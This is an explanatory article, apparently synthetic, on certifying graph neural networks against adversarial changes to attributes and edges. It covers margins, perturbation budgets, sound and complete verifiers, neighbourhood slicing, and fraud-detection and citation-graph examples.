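# Certifying the robustness of graph neural networks to discrete changes in the graph

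## What a graph neural network computes and what a certificate proves

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, the edges between them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its attributes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the attributes record which words each paper contains. In a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transactions. The model's prediction for a node depends on the attributes of that node and of the nodes around it, so someone who wants to change the prediction can alter the node itself, its neighbours, or the edges. A robustness certificate is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under every change in a stated set.

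In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) surveys the use of these models in twelve fields, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting, power grids and fraud detection. Fraud detection is the clearest case where attackers are a concern. A fraudster can open accounts and make payments, each of which adds a node or an edge to the graph on which the detector runs. As Bahi notes, the fraudster therefore has both the motive and the means to shift the prediction. In *Grad*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied accounts on the payment platform WeChat Pay and found that fraudsters build up ordinary-looking transaction histories and commit fraud only occasionally. By their measure, fraudulent accounts were 83.2% similar to benign ones, compared with 41.8% in a conventional fraud dataset from Amazon. This disguise changes the attributes and edges that the detector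 uses, although it is not evidence of calculated attacks on a neural network.

### How values move through the graph

In node classification, the network assigns a class to each node. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested their model on Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links with 1,433 word attributes per paper. They gave the model the topics of 20 papers from each of seven classes, and it had to predict the topics of others. In graph classification, the network assigns one class to the whole graph, for instance whether a molecule has some chemical property. A common method is to add up the final values of all the nodes and classify the total.

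The computation runs in $K$ rounds, or message-passing steps. In each step every node combines its own current values with those of its neighbours. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, write step $k$ at node $v$ as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\big\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\big\} + b^{(k)}\Big).$$

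Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's list of attributes and $N(v)$ is the set of nodes with an edge into $v$. At each step, the network multiplies the node's own values by a weight matrix $W_1$. It combines the neighbours' values into one list with an aggregation function and multiplies that list by a matrix $W_2$. It then adds the two products and a bias $b$, and the function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the matrices and biases, which all nodes share. The last step omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. After $K$ steps, the prediction for $v$ can depend on any node with a path of at most $K$ edges to $v$.

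The usual aggregation functions are sum, max and mean, and the choice affects what an attacker can do. Suppose a node has three neighbours with the values 2, 2 and 5. If an attacker deletes the edge from a neighbour with value 2, the sum falls from 9 to 7, the maximum stays at 5, and the mean rises from 3 to 3.5, because the mean also depends on the number of neighbours.

Kipf and Welling's own model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is a close relative and the one that much of the early certification work analysed. It has a single weight matrix per step and treats each node as one of its own neighbours:

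$$H^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(k-1)} W^{(k)}\Big), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

Each row of $H$ holds one node's values, and $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of edges, including the self-edge. The formula multiplies the value that passes from $u$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the two nodes' edge counts, to keep nodes with many neighbours from accumulating very large values.

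This degree normalisation complicates certification because deleting an edge removes a message and also reweights the messages that remain. Suppose a node $v$ has three neighbours, so $d_v = 4$, and one of them, $u$, has no other edges, so $d_u = 2$. The coefficient between them is $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35. If an attacker deletes one of $v$'s other edges, $d_v$ drops to 3 and the coefficient rises to $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41. Attribute changes are easier to analyse in a GCN than edge changes because they don't affect the coefficients.

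### The margin

An adversarial change, unlike random noise, is chosen to alter the prediction. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish test-time attacks, which happen after the weights are fixed, from poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data and so the weights. A proof about fixed weights covers only test-time attacks. They write that test-time certificates have advanced significantly, while certification against poisoning remains largely underexplored.

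To state such a proof one needs a number that measures how close the prediction is to changing. That number is the margin: the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, who proposed the first certificates for these networks, looked for the smallest margin that an attacker can achieve. Write $c^*$ for the predicted class, $c$ for a rival, $z_c(G')$ for the target node's score for class $c$ on a changed graph $G'$, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the perturbation set, which contains every graph that the attacker could produce as well as the original. The worst-case margin against $c$ is

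$$m(c) = \min_{G' \in \mathcal{P}} \big[\, z_{c^*}(G') - z_c(G') \,\big].$$

If $m(c)$ is positive for every rival class, no graph in $\mathcal{P}$ changes the prediction. Zügner and Günnemann applied this to attribute changes, but the definition also works when the graphs in $\mathcal{P}$ differ in their edges. Many networks convert the final scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which a verifier can ignore because it preserves the order of the scores.

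Liu and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero, which is a tie, as a failure. The proof also has to cover every rival class. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier tool, SCIP-MPNN, compares the predicted class with just one other to keep the computation tractable, which gives a weaker guarantee when there are more than two classes.

A certificate also does not show whether the prediction is correct. A detector may classify a fraudulent account as honest, and that wrong prediction may still be certified as robust.

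### A five-node example

Let $r$ and $s$ be leaf nodes with the value 2, and let $a$, $b$ and $t$ have the value 0. The edges are $r \to a$, $s \to b$, $a \to t$ and $b \to t$. The target node, whose prediction needs a certificate, is $t$. The network takes two steps with sum aggregation and gives a node's own value no weight, so $W_1 = 0$ in both steps.

In the first step, $a$ and $b$ each take the ReLU of their incoming sum, so $h_a = h_b = 2$. In the second step, $t$ gets a score of $h_a + h_b$ for class 1 and a constant score of 1, from the bias, for class 2. The margin is $h_a + h_b - 1 = 3$, so the network puts $t$ in class 1.

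Now suppose an attacker may delete $r \to a$ or $s \to b$, but not both, and can change nothing else. The perturbation set then contains three graphs.

| Graph | $h_a$ | $h_b$ | Margin at $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $r \to a$ deleted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $s \to b$ deleted | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest margin is 1, which is positive, so $t$ is certified. The table is a complete proof because it lists every graph the attacker could produce. If the attacker could delete both edges, there would be a fourth graph with a margin of $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, and the network would put $t$ in class 2 on that graph.

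A naive algorithm can in principle settle any question about edge changes by listing the permitted graphs and checking each one, as Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) observe in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*. But with 1,000 deletable edges and at most five deletions, the algorithm would have to run more than eight trillion graphs through the network. When an attribute can take any value in an interval, there is no finite list to check. Practical methods therefore have to reason about many graphs at once, and they differ largely in what they lose by doing so.

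### Robust, not robust or undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a question, and it can finish in three ways. It may prove that the margin is positive against every rival class on every permitted graph, which means the prediction is robust. It may find a permitted graph on which the predicted class changes. This counterexample shows that the prediction is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Or the verifier may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, which leaves the case undecided. Lu and colleagues label these outcomes UNSAT, SAT and UNKNOWN. The labels refer to whether an attack exists, so UNSAT means that the prediction is robust.

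*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines an algorithm as sound if every property it predicts to be true is true, and as complete if it predicts every true property to be true. A sound robustness verifier therefore never returns "robust" for a prediction that some permitted change would alter, and a complete one returns "robust" for every robust prediction. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always returned "undecided" would be sound, and one that always returned "robust" would be complete.

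An exact verifier is sound and complete, so given enough time, it returns "robust" or "not robust" for every case. Liu and colleagues also call exact verification "complete verification". But they limited each case in their experiments to 300 seconds, and a case that reaches such a limit is undecided in practice.

Sound but incomplete verifiers leave cases undecided for a different reason. They typically compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound proves that the margin is positive, but when the bound is negative, the margin may still be positive. In the five-node example, the worst-case margin is 1, so $t$ is robust, but a verifier that could prove only that the margin is at least −0.5 would leave $t$ undecided. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of neural networks, describes this as a "don't know" state that arises when the computed bounds are too loose to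 prove a true property.

How often a node gets neither a certificate nor a counterexample depends on the method and on the network. Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN in the ordinary way on Citeseer, another citation graph, and allowed up to 12 attribute changes around each target node. They obtained certificates for 17% of the nodes and counterexamples for about two thirds, so roughly one node in six was undecided. Across their three citation graphs, and at every number of changes they tried, the undecided share was at most 30%. The counterexamples show that the Citeseer network is fragile. The 17% figure alone would not show this, because a weak method of proof could also certify few nodes, so the undecided share should be reported along with the certified share.

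Counterexamples also help reveal what an attacker would do. One attribute in the Amazon fraud data is username length, which a user can easily manipulate. Liu and colleagues let only that attribute vary, between 1 and 10, for a network with mean aggregation, and their verifier found a successful attack on 29.1% of the nodes.

A sound verifier's guarantee may not hold for the deployed program, because verifiers usually analyse a network as a mathematical function with exact or full-precision arithmetic, and the program may compute something slightly different. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this difference to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors, and adds that the solvers behind some exact methods may contain heuristics that break soundness. The difference hardly matters for a margin as wide as the one in the five-node example, but it could matter when the worst-case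 margin is very close to zero.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Searching for a counterexample takes much less computation than proving that none exists, but even a strong attack can fail on a network that is not robust. Suppose the attacker in the five-node example may delete either edge or both, and an attack program tests only the deletion of each edge on its own. Both deletions leave a margin of 1, so the program finds no change of class. It misses the graph with both edges deleted, which is also in the perturbation set and on which the class does change.

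The same thing happened on a larger scale in research on defences for graph networks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) categorised 49 published defences and chose seven to study closely before they ran any experiments. Nearly all the published evaluations had used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tailored an attack to each of the seven, all of them lost a large part of their reported advantage, and some did worse than an undefended GCN.

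One of the seven, SVD-GCN, first replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. The new attack favoured edges that the approximation would keep, and it reduced accuracy on the citation graph Cora-ML to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. Earlier attacks had not revealed the extent of this vulnerability because they changed edges that the approximation filtered out.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark that tests verifiers on cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. If a verifier returns "robust" on one of these cases, the hidden counterexample proves that the verifier is unsound. The benchmark uses ordinary feedforward and residual networks rather than graph networks, but the same reasoning applies to both.

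Attacks and certificates are still worth running together because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note, a certificate typically gives a lower bound on the actual robustness and an attack gives an upper bound. For the node $t$, the enumeration proves that the prediction withstands either deletion alone, but the prediction changes when both edges are deleted. For these edges, the two bounds therefore meet at exactly one deletion.

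## Choosing which changes the certificate must cover

In the five-node example, the network stayed the same, and whether $t$ was robust depended only on the perturbation set. Anyone using a verifier therefore has to decide which changes belong in that set before running it.

### Counting changes instead of measuring distance

Certificates for image classifiers usually cover every input within a small distance of the original, often less than 0.1. Zügner and Günnemann point out that this fails for attributes that are 0 or 1, such as whether a paper contains a given word. Flipping one of these attributes moves the input by a distance of 1, so a certificate limited to smaller distances would not cover even one flip.

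A larger radius does not solve the problem if the distance is the largest change to any single attribute, a common choice for images. Flipping one attribute and flipping all of them both give a distance of 1, so a radius below 1 allows no flips and a radius of 1 or more allows any number. With Euclidean distance, $k$ flips give a distance of $\sqrt{k}$, so limiting the radius is equivalent to limiting the number of flips.

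Zügner and Günnemann count them directly. Let $X$ be the table of attributes, with one row $X_v$ per node, and let $\|\tilde X - X\|_0$ be the number of entries in which a changed table $\tilde X$ differs from it. Their perturbation set is

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{attr}} = \big\{\tilde X \text{ with entries } 0 \text{ or } 1 \;:\; \|\tilde X - X\|_0 \le Q,\;\; \|\tilde X_v - X_v\|_0 \le q \text{ for every node } v \big\}.$$

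The global budget $Q$ limits the total number of flips, and the local budget $q$ limits the number at each node. For real-valued attributes, Liu and colleagues instead give each attribute of each node its own permitted interval. This limits how far each value can move but not how many values can move at once.

### Fragile edges and edge budgets

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) proposed the first certificates for changes to edges. It separates fixed edges, which the attacker cannot change, from fragile ones, which the attacker can include or leave out. The analyst can also treat an edge as fragile when unsure whether it exists, so the same proof can cover errors in the data. With $m$ fragile edges and no limit on the number of changes, there are $2^m$ possible graphs.

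Write $E$ for the original edges and $F$ for the fragile ones, with $N(v)$ as before for the nodes with an edge into $v$. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, a changed graph with edges $\tilde E$ and neighbours $\tilde N(v)$ belongs to the perturbation set if

$$E \setminus F \subseteq \tilde E \subseteq E \cup F, \qquad |E \setminus \tilde E| + |\tilde E \setminus E| \le Q,$$
$$|N(v) \setminus \tilde N(v)| + |\tilde N(v) \setminus N(v)| \le q_v \;\text{ for every node } v.$$

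The first condition confines all changes to fragile edges. The second caps the total number of deletions and additions at the global budget, and the third caps the number of changes to the edges into each node. Setting $F = E$ allows only deletions, while including every pair of nodes in $F$ allows any edge to be added or deleted.

Equal budgets in two papers can mean different things. Bojchevski and Günnemann apply the local budget to the edges that leave a node, while Liu and colleagues apply it to the edges that enter one. Suppose that in the five-node example $a \to t$ and $b \to t$ are fragile, with $Q = 2$ and $q = 1$. Both edges enter $t$, so under Liu and colleagues' budget the attacker can delete only one of them, and the margin stays at 1. Under Bojchevski and Günnemann's budget the attacker can delete both, because they leave different nodes, and the margin falls to −1. Moving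 an edge can also count as two changes, a deletion and an addition, as it does in Gosch and colleagues' work on poisoning.

### Deletion, addition and the edges outside the fragile set

Many node-classification certificates cover only deletions. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built the verifier SCIP-MPNN, make this restriction in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* because allowing additions on a network of about 3,000 nodes would create too many possible graphs. For graph classification, where the graphs are smaller, they define a set that allows both additions and deletions and describe tests on it. However, Liu and colleagues state that SCIP-MPNN does not implement additions, so a user should check what the program covers as well as what the paper defines.

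Deletion-only certificates are a poor fit for fraud detection. A fraudster can make new payments at any time but usually cannot erase the record of old ones, so the certificate does not cover the easier attack.

Liu and colleagues allow edge additions, but only from a small fragile set $F$. For node classification, $F$ included one randomly chosen missing edge into each node. In their 11,944-node Amazon graph, the average node has about 11,900 missing incoming edges. They describe their verifier, GNNev, as exact with respect to the chosen $F$, so a "robust" result does not cover the rest of those edges. A real attacker would look for the most damaging edge instead of picking one at random.

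It makes more sense to build $F$ from what the attacker can do. In a payment network, for instance, $F$ could contain every possible edge from the accounts the analyst assumes the attacker controls. Bahi cautions that many published attacks let the attacker rewrite arbitrary edges, which a real adversary may not be able to do.

### Combined changes and new nodes

Zügner and Günnemann cover attribute changes and keep the edges fixed, while Bojchevski and Günnemann, and later Lu and colleagues, do the reverse. Having both certificates does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who combines the two kinds of change. In the five-node example, changing $r$ from 2 to 0 leaves a margin of 1, and so does deleting $s \to b$, but doing both gives a margin of −1. GNNev can handle attribute and edge changes together, although Liu and colleagues tested them separately.

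All of these sets also keep the list of nodes fixed, so they leave out an attacker who opens new accounts. Certificates against such injection attacks need a different set, such as the one in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which limits the number of injected nodes and the edges each may have. The paper's theorem also requires that the attacker add no more edges to a node than it already had, so an account with two edges is protected against at most two new ones. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) notes that injection adds edges, which is harder to certify against than deleting them.

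### Unequal costs and renumbered nodes

A plain budget treats every edit as equally hard for the attacker. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, let the user set four prices instead. If $n_X^+$ and $n_X^-$ are the numbers of attributes that the attacker switches on and off, and $n_A^+$ and $n_A^-$ the numbers of edges added and deleted, the set contains every graph with

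$$c_X^+ n_X^+ + c_X^- n_X^- + c_A^+ n_A^+ + c_A^- n_A^- \le \varepsilon.$$

Giving a kind of edit infinite weight rules it out. Earlier deterministic certificates could handle only weights of 1 and infinity, so they either ruled out a kind of edit or counted it the same as every other allowed kind. If adding an edge has weight 1, deleting one has weight 4, and the total weight can be at most $\varepsilon = 4$, the attacker can add up to four edges or delete one.

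On the citation graph Cora-ML, Schuchardt and colleagues could certify a much larger share of predictions at a given budget when each edge addition used more of that budget. Making each deletion use more had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that additions are much better at changing predictions. Some of the difference may come from their method, which classifies random copies of the graph in which each edge disappears with probability 0.8 and each missing edge appears with probability 0.001. This makes it much better suited to certifying against deletions. But they saw the same pattern for attributes when they extended Zügner and Günnemann's certificate, which uses no random copies. The amount of budget used by switching an attribute on affected the results more than the amount used by switching one off.

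Counting edits also exaggerates some differences between graphs. In the five-node example, deleting $r \to a$ and $s \to b$ and adding $r \to b$ and $s \to a$ takes four edits. But $r$ and $s$ have the same value, so the result is the original graph with two nodes renamed, and the margin at $t$ is still 3.

Schuchardt and colleagues argue that the distance between two graphs should be the graph edit distance, which is the number of edits that remain after the best renumbering of the nodes. This distance is hard to compute in general, but a verifier does not need to compute it, because renumbering the nodes of a graph network's input only renumbers its predictions. An ordinary certificate for $Q$ edits therefore covers every graph within $Q$ edits after renumbering, provided that each prediction is matched to the renumbered node.

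### One rival class or all of them

The strong objective requires the worst-case margin to be positive against every rival class, while the weak objective requires this for only one fixed rival class.

Hojny and colleagues define robustness by the strong objective, but in their experiments SCIP-MPNN checks only the weak one. It tests only one rival, the next class in the dataset's numbering, wrapping around from the last class to the first. Cora has seven classes, so five of the six rivals go unchecked, and the closest may be among them. If the worst-case margin is 2 against the checked rival and −0.5 against another, SCIP-MPNN returns "robust" even though a permitted change alters the prediction. Its counterexamples are still valid, because a class that loses to any rival is no longer the prediction.

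To compare the two tools fairly, Liu and colleagues ran GNNev with the weak objective as well. Both tools found that 94% of Cora's nodes were robust to one deletion. The share under the strong objective is therefore at most 94%.

### Whether the right answer stays the same

Robustness is desirable only for changes that do not change the correct answer. A person can look at a slightly altered image and confirm what it shows, but nobody can check a large graph this way.

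Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by using synthetic graphs. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, and two nodes were about four times as likely to share an edge if they were in the same class. Each node's attributes were random numbers scattered around the mean for its class. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could calculate any node's most likely class and see when an attack changed it. They then attacked target nodes by connecting them to nodes of the other class. The table gives the share of target nodes whose most likely class changed, for three distances between the class means.

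| Edges added at the target | Means 1 standard deviation apart | 3 apart | 5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as it had, plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At a distance of 5, the attributes alone almost always identify the class, so edges matter little. Where edges do matter, a budget of three changes is already large because most nodes have few edges.

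Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call a network over-robust if its prediction stays the same after changes to the graph have altered the node's most likely class. They tested a GCN with the class means half a standard deviation apart and let the attacker change as many edges as the target node had. Over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack, which chose new neighbours with similar attributes, and 11.4% under a stronger attack. They suspect over-robustness on Cora-ML too, where the typical node with a single edge withstood more than ten changes under a weak attack, but they cannot measure it because nobody knows the process that produced the real labels.

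A network can have a high certified share at a large budget and still be a poor classifier. For example, one that put every node in the same class would be certified at any budget.

One remedy is to tie the local budget to a node's number of edges, $d_v$. For graph classification, Hojny and colleagues set $q_v = \max(0,\, d_v - d_{\max} + s)$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of edges at any node and $s$ is a constant. If $d_{\max} = 4$ and $s = 2$, nodes with four edges can undergo two changes, nodes with three edges can undergo one, and all other nodes can undergo none. These graphs are undirected, so a change counts against the local budget at both ends of the edge, and every edge that touches a node with one or two edges is fixed. Even a global budget of 10% of the edges, the largest they tried, then covers far fewer graphs than it would if the changes could be made anywhere in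 the graph.

Whether a change preserves the label also depends on what the label means. A fraudster's account remains fraudulent however many honest-looking payments it makes, so a detector should ideally ignore those payments. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues raise a different case for social media, in which an attacker takes over an honest account. The new activity is then evidence that the account is no longer honest, and a detector that keeps returning "honest" is over-robust.

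The username attack from the Amazon data is realistic by this standard, since changing a username does not change whether an account is fraudulent. It succeeded on 29.1% of 1,000 sampled nodes, chosen from those that the network had classified correctly and that had between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. The sampling also aimed for equal numbers of fraudulent and honest accounts, so the figure does not estimate the share of all Amazon accounts at risk. When Liu and colleagues let one attribute at a time take any value between its minimum and maximum in the data, the most damaging attribute changed up to 75.8% of predictions, though a user may have no way to produce many of those values.

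The results on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, are harder to interpret. The task is to predict whether a molecule has a certain property, and the attacker could change one edge, which represents a chemical bond. For mean aggregation, GNNev found 12.7% false positives, but some of the altered graphs are not valid molecules. These invalid counterexamples disprove robustness for the stated perturbation set, and they could matter if the software accepts graphs without checking them, but they are not evidence that the network would misclassify a real compound. A fragile set cannot fully exclude such graphs, because whether an atom has too many bonds depends on all its edges together. The verifier would need an extra constraint on valid structures.

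## Why neighbours enlarge the check, and which nodes can be left out

For a given perturbation set, the work of checking depends largely on how many nodes can influence the target, because the attacker may be able to change any of them.

### How many cases one budget covers

In Cora-ML, each node is a paper with 2,879 word attributes. Suppose an attacker flips exactly 12 attributes. If all 12 must be at one node, there are $\binom{2879}{12}$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{32}$, ways to choose them. If the attacker can spread the flips over ten nodes, the 12 can be any of 28,790 attributes, and there are about $6.8 \times 10^{44}$ ways to choose them. That is about $10^{12}$ times as many cases, because there are about ten times as many options for each of the 12 flips.

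Only a small local budget reduces this number. Zügner and Günnemann set theirs to 1% of the attributes, about 29 flips per node on Cora-ML. An attacker with a global budget of 12 flips cannot reach that limit.

Zügner and Günnemann found that nodes with a medium number of neighbours were the most robust, so having more cases to check does not always make a node easier to attack. They suggest that many neighbours give an attacker more places to make changes, while a node with few neighbours depends more heavily on each one. The classes of the neighbours also matter. For almost all the Cora-ML nodes that they could certify against 50 or more flips, the network gave at least 80% of the nodes in the neighbourhood the same class as the target.

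### How fast the neighbourhood grows

Write $\mathcal{N}_j(t)$ for the target $t$ together with every node that has a path of at most $j$ edges to $t$. If every node has $d$ incoming edges and no two paths lead back to the same node, the $K$-hop neighbourhood contains

$$|\mathcal{N}_K(t)| = 1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^K$$

nodes.

| Incoming edges per node | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
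| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |

Real neighbourhoods overlap, so they are often smaller than this. The Amazon fraud graph has about 29 incoming edges per node, for which the formula gives some 26,000 nodes at $K=3$, more than twice the number in the whole graph. But a node's neighbourhood can also be much larger than the average suggests, since one well-connected neighbour adds all of its own neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested only Amazon and Yelp nodes with at most 200 nodes within three hops, so their running times on those graphs don't show how fast GNNev is on larger neighbourhoods.

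GNNev translates the question into a system of constraints and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The system has a Boolean (yes-or-no) variable for each fragile edge, which records whether the attacker changes it. It also has real-valued variables for each node's values before and after the ReLU, for the combined message from its neighbours, and for each edge's contribution to that message. Liu and colleagues give an upper limit of $N^2$ Boolean variables and $5N^2D$ real ones, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the $K$-hop neighbourhood and $D$ is the sum of the widths of all layers, including the input. With $K=3$, going from two incoming edges per node to ten raises $N^2$ from 225 to 1,234,321.

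These are upper limits, and the actual system can be far smaller, because the $N^2$ allows for a fragile edge between every pair of nodes. If the attacker can only delete edges, the 15-node neighbourhood has 14 fragile edges and the 1,111-node neighbourhood has 1,110, with one Boolean variable for each. The number of real-valued variables also falls. The Amazon network has 25 attributes, two hidden layers of width 32 and two classes, so $D = 91$, and the limit for the larger neighbourhood is about 562 million real-valued variables. Counting the variables in the formulas for sum aggregation gives 70,334, which is still about 37 times the 1,926 for the smaller neighbourhood, with the same network and the same $K$.

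An extra message-passing step makes the check slower for the same reason. With three steps and sum aggregation, GNNev settled every Cora node within 300 seconds at each of five deletion budgets. Lu and colleagues ran it on four-step networks, with the same time limit and also against a single rival class, and it settled 7,509 of 10,832 cases (69%). The two teams trained their own networks and used different hardware, so the extra step may not explain the whole drop.

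### Leaving out nodes step by step

A verifier can ignore every node outside $\mathcal{N}_K(t)$, and it can stop tracking most of the remaining nodes before the last step. In the five-node example, where $K$ is 2, the first step uses the attributes of $r$ and $s$ to compute the values of $a$ and $b$. The second step uses only $a$, $b$ and $t$, so the verifier does not have to compute new values for $r$ and $s$. In general, only the nodes in $\mathcal{N}_{K-k}(t)$ matter after step $k$. Zügner and Günnemann call this slicing, because at each step they cut the matrices down to the rows and columns still needed for the target.

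Slicing performs step $k$ only for the nodes in $\mathcal{N}_{K-k}(t)$. To show that this does not change the result, we prove by induction that, on any one graph, the sliced and full computations agree on all of those nodes after every step $k$.

The claim holds at $k=0$, before the first step, because both computations start from the same attributes. Suppose it holds after step $k-1$, so the two computations agree on $\mathcal{N}_{K-k+1}(t)$, and let $v$ be any node in $\mathcal{N}_{K-k}(t)$. The new value of $v$ depends only on the previous values of $v$ and of the nodes with an edge into $v$. Each of those nodes has a path to $t$ that is at most one edge longer than the path from $v$, so they all belong to $\mathcal{N}_{K-k+1}(t)$, and both computations give $v$ the same new value. After step $K$, the only node left is $t$, with the same scores as in the full computation.

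For a certificate, this must hold on every graph in the perturbation set. Attribute changes don't change any paths, so one slice works for every case. Deletions can only remove paths, and Hojny and colleagues point out that the neighbourhood after any deletions is therefore a subset of the original one. The original slice still contains every node that matters.

Slicing also leaves the worst-case margin unchanged. If we undo the part of any permitted change to the whole graph that lies outside the slice, the remaining change still respects both budgets and has the same effect on $t$. But the verifier must allow the full global budget inside the slice, because the attacker could use all of it there.

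Only edges that enter a node in $\mathcal{N}_{K-1}(t)$ can affect the target. There are about $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ ways to delete exactly five of Cora's 5,429 edges, but if only 14 edges can affect the target, there are 2,002 ways to delete five of them. Slicing at every step also reduces the number of ReLUs, which later sections show are a main source of difficulty. With 1,111 nodes, three steps and a width of 32, the two hidden layers contain 71,104 ReLUs if the verifier keeps every node throughout, but 3,904 if it keeps 111 nodes after the first step and 11 after the second.

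RobLight, the verifier of Lu and colleagues, also uses distance from the changed edge. It examines many graphs that differ by a single edge. Changing an edge into $w$ can affect only $w$ in the first step, $w$ and the nodes it points to in the second, and nodes at most $k-1$ edges beyond $w$ by step $k$. RobLight recomputes only the values that are close enough to the change to be affected and close enough to the target to matter, and it stores the others. Without this reuse, its average time on four-step Cora networks with max aggregation rose from 0.022 to 0.166 seconds.

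Papers count layers differently, so it is easy to get the number of hops wrong by one. Zügner and Günnemann count the input as the first layer, so their network with $L$ layers has $L-1$ message-passing steps and needs an $(L-1)$-hop neighbourhood. Their test network has $L=3$ and needs two hops. Liu and colleagues do not count the input, so their three-layer networks need three hops. Keeping an extra hop only slows the verifier, but leaving out a necessary one can produce a false certificate. In the five-node example, a verifier that kept only one hop and held the values of $a$ and $b$ at 2 would never consider the edges $r \to a$ and $s \to b$. It would certify $t$ even against an attacker who can delete both edges, although deleting them makes the margin −1.

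Slicing helps much less in graph classification, where every node matters at every step. With a budget of five deletions, GNNev settled all 2,708 nodes of Cora, in about seven seconds each on average, but only 152 of the 600 graphs in the protein dataset ENZYMES, which have 33 nodes on average. The ENZYMES graphs are also harder because they are denser than Cora. Slicing doesn't help with node classifiers based on PageRank either, because they let each node influence every node it has a path to, however long the path.

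### What added edges cost

Checking only a slice of the original graph can give a wrong result if the attacker can add edges. Suppose the five-node example has a sixth node $x$, with the value −2 and no edges, and the attacker can add $x \to a$ and $x \to b$. Since $x$ has no path to $t$ in the original graph, the slice leaves it out. A verifier that checked only that slice would find no permitted change and return "robust". But adding both edges reduces the incoming sums of $a$ and $b$ to $2 - 2 = 0$ each, and the margin falls to −1.

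The remedy is to compute the slice on the graph with edges $E \cup F$, which contains every original edge and every edge the attacker may add. Every graph in the perturbation set has a subset of these edges, so no node is closer to $t$ in any of those graphs than in the combined graph. The induction then works for every graph in the set.

How much this costs depends on $F$. Cora has 5,429 edges but $2{,}708 \times 2{,}707 = 7{,}330{,}556$ ordered pairs of different nodes. If the attacker may connect any pair, every node is one hop from the target and the verifier has to keep the whole graph until the last step. Hojny and colleagues write each step for this case as a sum over all nodes, with a variable for each possible edge that switches its term on or off:

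$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u \in V} A_{u,v}\, W_{u \to v}^{(k)}\, h_u^{(k-1)} + b_v^{(k)}\Big), \qquad A_{u,v} \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $V$ is the set of all nodes. When the edges are fixed, each $A_{u,v}$ is a constant, and a message-passing step is no harder to analyse than a layer of an ordinary neural network. When the attacker can change an edge, its $A_{u,v}$ is unknown, and the formula multiplies it by the neighbour's value, which is also unknown.

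A small fragile set limits the computation. The tests by Liu and colleagues allowed one possible new edge into each node. A neighbourhood with two incoming edges per node then has at most three per node, so at $K=3$ it can grow from 15 nodes to 40. In those tests, GNNev settled every case on Cora, Amazon and Yelp. On Citeseer with max aggregation, it left 2 of 3,312 nodes unsettled at a budget of one addition, 78 at five and 152 at ten. Liu and colleagues found these problems easier than their deletion problems because, they explain, far fewer edges could change in each one. They warn that a large $F$ can slow the verifier notably.

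The fragile set suggested earlier for payment networks, which contains every possible edge from a few accounts under the attacker's control, is also manageable in this respect. Each controlled account $c$ is one hop from the target in the combined graph and brings in only its own $(K-1)$-hop neighbourhood:

$$\mathcal{N}_K^{E \cup F}(t) = \mathcal{N}_K(t) \,\cup \bigcup_{c} \mathcal{N}_{K-1}(c).$$

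With five such accounts, two original incoming edges per node and $K=3$, the slice has at most $15 + 5 \times 7 = 50$ nodes, however large the payment network is. Even so, up to 105 new edges could affect the target, and there are about 97 million ways to add five of them.

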